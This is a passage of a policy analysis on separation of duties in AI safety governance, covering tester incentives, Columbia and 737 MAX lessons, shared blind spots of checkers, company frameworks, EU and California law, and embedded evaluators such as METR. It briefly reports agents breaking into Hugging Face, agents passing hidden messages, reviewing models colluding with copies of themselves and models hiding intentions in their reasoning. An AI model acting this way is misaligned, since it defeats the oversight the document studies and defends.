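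Pay is harder to get right. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their validations. Many employees of AI companies also own shares, which creates a conflict that changing reporting lines can't remove. If a tester owns $2 million in shares and a delayed launch would cut the share price by 5%, reporting a serious flaw that delays the launch would cost the tester $100,000. The company could pay testers more in cash and less in shares. At a minimum, it should not give them bonuses for launching on time.

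The team under review should not fund its reviewers or choose their evidence. If reviewers have to ask that team for records, the team decides what they see, so they need their own access to the logs. They also need to be able to interpret the logs. The 2011 guidance describes a model's developer as an important source of information, but not one to rely on alone, and reviewers who can't interpret the logs would have to rely on the developer alone.

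Testers also need the power to stop work. If they can only object, they have to persuade someone before the launch date. Software that won't release the weights until testers sign keeps the model from launching while a dispute is unresolved. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted bank validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers, and a manager with enough stature to get problems fixed. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model until it had dealt with them, except under very tight constraints. The 2026 guidance allows urgent use before validation is complete, with limits or closer monitoring in the meantime. An AI company could adopt a similar exception, but someone other than the launch team should decide what is urgent.

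Internal auditors need to be able to bring concerns to the board quickly, but they should not be able to veto a launch. With a veto, they would share responsibility for a decision they later have to audit.

Finally, people who disagree need protection. A company can easily write a rule against retaliation, but employees will judge the rule by how the company treated the last person who spoke up.

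A good practical test of separation of duties, taken from the 2011 guidance, is whether there is a pattern of cases in which validators changed a model or how the bank used it. A developer's board could ask for the last five launches that testers delayed or altered. If there are none, the testers probably lack influence, though the models may all have been excellent.

### Columbia and the authority to grant waivers

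On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. Engineers tried to get images of the damage, but managers did not pursue the images. Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and because those shuttles had all returned safely, managers saw it as a maintenance issue. The managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget could also waive its technical requirements. NASA had separate safety staff, but they depended on the shuttle programme for resources and couldn't do detailed analyses of their own. The board concluded that cost and schedule pressure could easily influence safety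 decisions without anyone intending it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

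The power to decide what counts as an anomaly is easy to overlook. If an AI developer's launch team decides whether odd behaviour in a test is a finding, it can prevent an investigation without breaking any rule.

Hindsight about one accident can't prove that a technical authority would have saved Columbia. The board also studied the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 and keeps technical authority separate from the managers of submarine projects. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat in the previous half-century. It has since lost one, the Scorpion, which wasn't SUBSAFE-certified. SUBSAFE also includes strict design rules and record-keeping, so separation explains only part of the improvement.

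### Boeing's in-house certification staff

NASA's safety staff lacked resources of their own. At Boeing, the checkers had formal authority from a regulator but still feared for their jobs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that new aircraft are safe, but it doesn't have enough staff to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing paid its checkers and managed their careers while they acted for the FAA.

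In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who acted for the FAA. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences if they reported it. Within three years, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The committee found that several of the employees acting for the FAA knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a 2012 simulator session, and that none of them had told the FAA.

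The survey measured perceptions, so it can't show how many approvals were wrong. The pilot's slow response might also have gone unreported without any pressure. Even so, a company in which more than a quarter of the checkers worry about reporting pressure can't assume all is well when they report no problems. An AI developer could run the same survey among its testers every year at almost no cost, as long as someone other than their managers collects the answers and the board sees them.

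Boeing later reorganised the group. An expert panel convened by the FAA reported in February 2024 that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. The panel found that retaliation was still possible through salaries and the rankings that determine whom the company furloughs first.

### When the checker misses the same flaws

If a model and its safeguards have 100 flaws and the builders catch 80, 20 remain. An independent checker who catches 70% of flaws would find 14 of those and leave 6, assuming the flaws the builders missed are no harder for the checker to find than the others.

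Now suppose that the builders and the checker are both blind to half of the 20 flaws, perhaps because neither has imagined that agents might leave each other messages on a server. The checker can't find any of those 10. The checker finds 7 of the other 10, which leaves 13 flaws, more than twice as many as before.

Suppose the builders miss *m* flaws, and the checker shares the blind spots behind a fraction *s* of them and catches a fraction *c* of the rest. Then *m* × (1 − *c*(1 − *s*)) flaws remain. With *m* = 20 and *s* = 0.5, 10 flaws remain even if the checker catches everything outside the shared blind spots. A much less skilled checker who shares none of the builders' blind spots but catches only half of the flaws also leaves 10.

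Hiring more checkers with the same blind spots soon stops helping. One more, working separately, would reduce the 13 flaws to about 11, and no number of them could reduce the total below 10. A checker with a different background who catches only 30% of those 13 would leave about 9.

Having a checker can also make the builders careless. Suppose they catch 70 of 100 flaws instead of 80 because they expect someone else to find the rest. If half of the remaining 30 are in shared blind spots, the checker leaves 19.5 on average, barely fewer than the 20 that careful builders would have left without a checker.

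These numbers are invented, but people do share blind spots. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program to the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some parts of the problem were apparently hard in the same way for everyone.

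At an AI company, the builders often train the checkers, because nobody else knows how the model works. The builders explain which dangers matter, which tests are good, and which strange results to ignore. This training makes the checkers more competent but also more likely to share the builders' blind spots. A company can limit this by having checkers list the dangers themselves before they see the builders' list, and by hiring some people from other fields, such as hacking or accident investigation.

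The problem is worse when an AI model reviews the work of a similar model. Two copies of the same model have the same training, so a mistake that looks reasonable to one will often look reasonable to the other. Different models are not fully independent either. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour answers from models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Models may therefore share more of their blind spots over time. A reviewing model might also collude with a copy of itself by judging its work too leniently. Using another company's model to review some of the work would probably help, as would conventional software that compares facts, such as a fingerprint check.

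A company can estimate how many blind spots its builders and checkers share by planting 100 flaws and having each group look for them separately. If, for example, the builders miss 20 and the checkers miss 37, they would both miss about 7 of the same flaws if their errors were independent, since 20% of 37 is 7.4. If both miss the same 13, their blind spots overlap. The true overlap may be larger, because the test includes only flaws that someone thought to plant.

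### Does separation lose expertise?

A rule that excludes the people who trained a model from checking it may waste useful knowledge, because they know more about the model than anyone else. In the example above, an outsider who shares none of the builders' blind spots but catches only 30% of the remaining flaws leaves 14, while the well-trained checker who shares half of those blind spots leaves 13.

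Separation of duties still allows builders to take part in testing. The Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that a model's developers may be the best people to do some of the validation, provided that an independent party reviews it critically and does further checks. At an AI company, builders could run a complicated test while testers choose the test, watch it, and receive the raw results.

People can also move from building models to testing them, and they bring valuable knowledge when they do. A two-year wait like the one for audit partners would be impractical, because more than six major models would come out in that time at a rate of about one every 110 days. It makes more sense to bar people only from checking models they worked on and close descendants of those models.

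### Does separation slow the work down?

Separating testers from builders delays a model's launch, but how much depends on when the testers start. If they first see the model after the builders have finished, every day of testing adds to the delay. They could instead write their tests during training and try them on early checkpoints, leaving only the final version to test at the end.

The company can also avoid sending every decision to the checkers. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson describes how managers in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme choose freely among options that the technical authority has already declared acceptable, and return to the authority only if they want something else. An AI developer could similarly approve standard environments for running agents, so that researchers who use them don't have to wait for approval.

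Schuett argues that delay can benefit a company, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is weak support for safety checks, because investors reacted to a public embarrassment and would not have noticed a skipped test. Some delays only hurt the company. It should still accept them where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as publishing a model's weights, and avoid them where a mistake would be easy to reverse.

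### What can a small team do?

The alternative controls that COSO and GAO ask for in such cases are often called compensating controls. Suppose only six people at a company understand its tests for biological weapons. They can't form five independent groups, but each could review a colleague's work, with software choosing the reviewer at random. If one of them wanted to hide a bad result and had one accomplice among the other five, the accomplice would get the review only one time in five. The chance of hiding three bad results in a row would be less than 1%.

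Random assignment helps against collusion, but colleagues who review each other's work all year may still go easy on one another. It also doesn't correct for shared blind spots. The company could therefore store the raw results where the six can't alter them, have a manager from another department read a sample, and bring in an outside biologist for the most important tests.

Most compensating controls detect a mistake after someone has made it, so they are a poor substitute for separation when the action is irreversible. If only one qualified person is available to approve the release of a model's weights, the company should wait until a second is available. A shortage of staff is also a weaker excuse for frontier developers than for most companies. An expert in biological weapons may be hard to replace, but a company with thousands of employees can easily assign different people to administer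 access, keep the logs and approve exceptions.

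## How far do AI developers separate duties, and what does the law ask?

A company with thousands of employees can separate most safety duties, and its safety framework is the obvious place to show that it has. Most frameworks describe how the company approves a model but not who checks the approval. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compared the frameworks of twelve developers. Ten scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to proceed with a model, but seven scored zero for internal audit.

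### OpenAI

OpenAI's own teams test a model, and a Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, this group consists of leaders from several departments, who recommend the safeguards a model needs. The company's top leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, oversees these decisions and can reverse them. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved any safety concerns. Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 on the condition that the committee have the power to halt a release.

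On paper, different people advise, decide and oversee. But leadership can decide without the advisory group, so the advice is easy to bypass. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that the conclusions of its new safety reviews "may be reviewed" with the group. That wording leaves the group's review optional, so it could miss the research stage, where OpenAI had its worst failure when agents broke into Hugging Face.

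It is harder to tell how separate the testers are. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* (Yeniçağ). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in the design of models and products. That is an advantage, since flaws are usually easier to fix early, but the merger also appears to give some builders and testers the same boss. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

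OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. It would be useful to know who raised the objection that evidently influenced this decision.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document for complying with Californian and European law, adds some of the monitoring that the older framework lacked. OpenAI promises ongoing legal and compliance reviews of whether staff follow the framework, and an assessment of the framework itself at least every 12 months. If OpenAI finds that it has broken its European commitments, it will draw up a plan to fix the breach. But the document names no internal audit function. Lawyers and compliance officers can do useful checks, but they are part of management. The clearest separation of duties in the document is approval by several people, which OpenAI lists among its protections against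 theft of the weights of unreleased models.

This leaves a lot of responsibility with the Safety and Security Committee. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined it in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also urged outsiders to judge every developer by behaviour and results that they can verify. This is sound advice for judging the committee, because its discussions are private.

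### Anthropic

Anthropic combines several duties in one job. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved decisions to train or release models, oversaw how the company carried out the policy, and received anonymous reports from employees who thought it had broken the policy. Anthropic says its governance commitments in version 3.4, in force since July 2026, are similar to the earlier ones.

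An officer who approves a release and then handles complaints about it may have to judge their own decision. Anthropic partly addressed this by promising a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. But in October 2024 it appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the role, which gave him a leading part in both the research and the approval of its results. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell from version 2.2 of the company's policy whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them.

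Anthropic's more unusual safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust new powers over its Risk Reports, which are regular public assessments of how dangerous its models are. The Trust can now request an outside review of a report, must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, and receives regular briefings. Requiring the Trust's approval is better than letting management choose the reviewers alone, but management still proposes them.

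In a commentary on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, Mowshowitz counts the chief executive, the board and the Trust among those who can veto large advances in capability. He adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders still mostly have to trust the company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on how the company reviews models before internal use. It also includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude may well catch mistakes in the argument, but it is hardly independent, since the report assesses Claude models.

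In version 2.2, Anthropic promised a yearly outside review, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the company had written a required safety report without checking whether the report was right. Version 2.2 also provided for internal compliance reviews but named no internal audit function.

### The other four companies

The table compares all six companies on the same questions. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks, as analysed by Stelling and colleagues. Those for OpenAI and Anthropic combine information from the documents above.

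| Company | Who tests? | Who advises? | Who decides? | Who audits? | What does the board do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own teams, with outside experts if it chooses | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Legal and compliance reviewers; no internal audit named | A committee can reverse decisions |
| Anthropic | Its own teams, with some outside review | Staff and outside experts; no standing committee in version 2.2 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with board and Trust involved in large advances | Internal and outside compliance reviewers; no internal audit named in version 2.2 | Approves the policy and receives reports |
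| Google DeepMind | Its own teams, with optional outside input | Not named | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", not identified | A governance review by an unnamed body | Little or nothing stated |
| Meta | Its own teams, with outside experts "where relevant" | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | Not stated | Little or nothing stated |
| Microsoft | The company, at least every six months | No committee named | Senior executives with delegated authority | Corporate internal audit, but its scope is unclear | Little or nothing stated |
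| xAI | The company, with some provision for outside reviewers | No committee named | Unclear | The company reviews its own compliance | Little or nothing stated |

The answers in the first column vary the least. Every company does its own testing, and none of the texts makes clear that the testers report to someone with no responsibility for the launch. That separate reporting line is one of the first things a company needs to get right, as argued in the previous section.

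Microsoft best explains who owns a risk, and it is the only developer that refers to an existing internal audit department. This may be because it is an old company with ordinary corporate controls to cite. Google is also a large listed company, yet its AI laboratory identifies almost nobody in these roles. Google may well have suitable people, in which case naming them would take little effort.

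### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work or have worked at the non-profit SaferAI, used its risk management framework as their benchmark. They divided it into 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion, for 780 scores in all. Zero means the company's framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means decent detail with important gaps, and 100% is the highest possible standard. A company that says it "may" do something scores lower than one that says it "will". One researcher gave the first governance scores, and two others reviewed them for consistency between companies.

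Anthropic came first overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. In governance, Anthropic led with 49%, against a median of 20%. These are some of the results that bear on separation of duties:

| What the framework provides for | Highest score | Companies at 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | 9 of 12 |
| A board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | 9 of 12 |
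| An oversight body outside the board | Anthropic, 75% | 11 of 12 |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | 8 of 12 |
| People whose job is to challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | 7 of 12 |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | Nobody, 0% | 12 of 12 |

The seven companies that scored zero on internal audit were Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%, while Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10%. Even Microsoft's 50% is a little generous, because its framework only falls under corporate procedures that include internal audit. Its auditors might check whether the safeguards work, or only whether staff completed the required paperwork.

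Anthropic scored 25% on board oversight because its board received reports but had no designated risk committee. OpenAI and Naver scored higher, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less.

A company that scores zero may still have auditors. As listed companies, Amazon and Meta must check their financial controls, and the people who do this could in principle look at AI safety too. The scores also depend on how strict the question is. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found accountability measures in all twelve frameworks, but it counted any intention to set up internal or external oversight.

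Another reason for caution is that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall and scored highest for external audits. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether G42's scores are too generous.

The most useful result may be what Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling, the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion. Such a company would score 75% in governance, almost four times the median, but only 39% in risk analysis. They suggest that companies could adopt good governance from their peers now, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. This fits the earlier finding that the parts of quality management that concern people's conduct transfer best to AI.

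Several frameworks have changed since the scoring, which covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. OpenAI has added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and in August it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. If the frameworks were scored again, OpenAI would probably get credit for its yearly assessments and Anthropic for the Trust's new powers. It is less clear that either company would gain much on internal audit.

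Newer frameworks aren't always stricter. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs during the scoring, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become vaguer or weaker without a clear explanation.

### Following the published rules

A company's practice can exceed or fall short of what it publishes. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work. Monitoring should work roughly this way, with findings that lead to changes and a public account of both, but Anthropic itself judged how serious its lapses were and relaxed its own rule.

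Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives less flattering examples. She writes for The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, so her account is partisan, but the cases are specific.

In August 2025 xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit.

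OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026. It classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, and its framework seemed to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Gallagher points out that OpenAI has no reliable test for that ability, and that no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

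Both companies may have had defensible readings of their rules, but each company wrote the rule, tested the model and interpreted the result itself, while wanting to launch. An internal auditor could have told the board beforehand that management was relying on a disputed interpretation.

In remarks that Gallagher quotes, Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, recalls enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the policy might otherwise have forced a costly slowdown. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. Even so, the pressure is a good reason to give such judgements to people who would not lose out from a slowdown.

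### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's rules come closer than any others now in force to requiring separation of duties. The AI Act applies to companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. These companies can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

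Commitment 8 of that chapter divides responsibility for severe risks into four roles:

- **Oversight:** A board committee or another independent body supervises how the company manages these risks.
- **Ownership:** Executives manage the risks that come from their own part of the business.
- **Support and monitoring:** Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the risk owners and checks their work.
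- **Assurance:** Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board or another independent body whether the whole process is adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

This is the three lines model with a board on top. The strictest requirement is that the executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also be responsible for core business such as research or product development. A vice-president for research and safety could not hold that role. OpenAI may have given it to someone else, perhaps its chief compliance officer, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't identify anyone. The framework does give oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU.

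The Code gives companies some flexibility. A company that assigns the roles in this way can presume that it has met the requirement, but it may try to meet it differently, and much of the text applies only "as appropriate". Outsiders would also find it difficult to check compliance. OpenAI, for example, describes its public document as a summary of the framework it keeps for the Code, so the EU's AI Office can see more than the public can.

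The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for severe risks before putting it on the market. Signatories are exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if an early search finds no suitable evaluators. The second exception could become important because few people can do this work. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model for further study.

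OpenAI's public framework is more loosely worded. Under it, the company "may" seek input from outside experts, which "may include" independent evaluators. The Code still applies to OpenAI, but an employee who read only the framework could reasonably think that outside testing was optional.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

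### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

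In the framework, the company must describe how it uses third parties to assess those risks and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the rules. It doesn't have to use any particular third party or form of governance. A company could probably comply by writing that it sometimes consults outside experts and that its managers review each other's decisions. An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel.

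*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind this approach. Companies know the most about their models, and the technology changes too fast for legislators to prescribe good practice. The law therefore trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. Over time, this should also produce evidence for better laws. Much depends on how California settles questions such as which companies to cover and how detailed a framework must be.

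Gallagher, by contrast, thinks the law leaves verification to the companies, because nobody independent has to confirm that they followed their frameworks. Her argument seems stronger for now. The state receives incident reports and its attorney general can sue, but SB 53 doesn't provide for inspectors to go into a company and look for untested checkpoints. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, and they don't regard SB 53 as the final step. Their report also has close ties to the people it concerns. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

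The law also has the side effect of giving companies a reason to promise less, since they can be fined for breaking promises they publish. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* for legal purposes, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary policy. OpenAI now has two documents as well. If a developer includes separation of duties only in its voluntary document, California may be unable to enforce it.

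The fines are small in any case, at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. The maximum European fine on the same revenue would be about $600 million.

California is much stricter about auditors in cybersecurity. Regulations from its privacy agency, also in force since January 2026, require many businesses that handle large amounts of personal data to have their cybersecurity audited every year. The auditor may be an employee or an outsider but must be independent, and may not audit work they helped to design or run. If the company uses its own staff, the most senior auditor must report to an executive who isn't directly responsible for cybersecurity. The largest businesses must complete their first audits by April 2028.

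These rules protect personal data and don't require an auditor to check whether an AI model can escape its test environment. But they show that a legislature or regulator can require internal separation in a few sentences, without settling any scientific question about AI. California could apply nearly the same wording to the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires.

### New York and Congress

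New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't require internal separation of duties or outside audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. An office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies, which could be valuable because financial regulators are used to asking banks who checks whose work. Singer and colleagues note that Illinois has also followed California's example.

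| Rule | Whom it binds | Internal separation? | Outside assessment? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Yes, with some flexibility | Yes, with exceptions | In force; the Commission can fine companies under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No, but they must describe their governance | No, but they must describe their use of third parties | In force |
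| California's cybersecurity audit rules | Many businesses that handle personal data | Yes, for auditors of cybersecurity | Optional, if internal auditors are independent | In force; first audits due by April 2028 |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody yet | No duty yet | No duty yet | Proposed in Congress |

A federal law could replace much of this. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification in their place. One proposed federal law is the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls a variation on that Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't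 sure it would be better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that the draft seemed to set an extremely high threshold for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

Amodei has since called for tougher legislation. Under his proposal, government agencies or licensed private organisations would have to test frontier models, and regulators could block a company from releasing a model, training it or using it internally. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists five principles in the proposal, including independent testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. None of the five would require a developer to separate duties among its own staff.

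## On what terms do outside evaluators work at AI companies?

Before September 2026, outside evaluators of an AI company's safety work mostly tested a model or reviewed what the company had written about itself. They usually worked from their own offices, with whatever material the company sent them. METR worked this way in 2025, a year before six of its staff began working inside Anthropic, and it openly acknowledged how much it had to take on trust.

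### METR's review in 2025

Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with this conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning.

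METR saw material that the public didn't: the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 hadn't crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. It also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability.

METR found it harder to check the answers. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, to find out whether their accounts would match the company's. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview can't show much. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into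 the newer model, and it relied on the company's statement that no employee had reported a relevant breach of the safety policy.

METR's most useful question was about the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put only negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but a reviewer who accepted the list of answers without asking for details would have repeated the mistake.

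Anthropic had the right to check METR's text for confidential information before publication, but made no changes. METR's later review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was much less favourable. It found that the section on AI speeding up AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a staff survey, and it criticised the survey's sample size and framing (METR, 2026). METR was therefore free to disagree in public, although it still depended on Anthropic for nearly all of its evidence.

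### The pledges and the White House accord

Clubic reported that Amodei, in his essay of 12 September 2026, made embedded evaluators the first step of a plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that Altman responded the same day that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea".

Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. One of its four commitments is to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which presumably means no court can enforce them. The commitment to outside evaluation is also weaker than Altman's promise, because a company could arguably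 keep it by letting a specialist test one model for a week.

In negotiations with evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. This conflict is hard to avoid because the details of how a company trained a model may be both a valuable secret and some of the best evidence of whether the model is safe.

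On 14 October METR published its own proposals, which called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes another request, that evaluators experimenting on unreleased models ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October and granted much of what METR had asked for.

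### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what an evaluator needs. The first is expertise, including knowledge of how tests can mislead. The second is independence, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. The others are enough access and the freedom to publish.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators different levels of access and publication rights, arranged in tiers. In the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. In the second tier, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic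 can require redactions, which the evaluators can criticise publicly. The third tier, which only METR has reached so far, has similar publication rights and adds access close to an employee's.

METR's six people have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. METR can publish its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance.

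Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Clubic explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share these details when they really matter. The worry is reasonable, since METR's *Updates* reports that attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

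The embedded team works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its material. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people who can check the team's conclusions.

Accenture's terms are less clear. In September Anthropic promised Accenture's evaluators access "comparable to an employee's" but admitted that the details were unsettled, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. In October Anthropic said that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so the September promise was evidently a goal.

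### How redaction worked in November

In a separate project, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the

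true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

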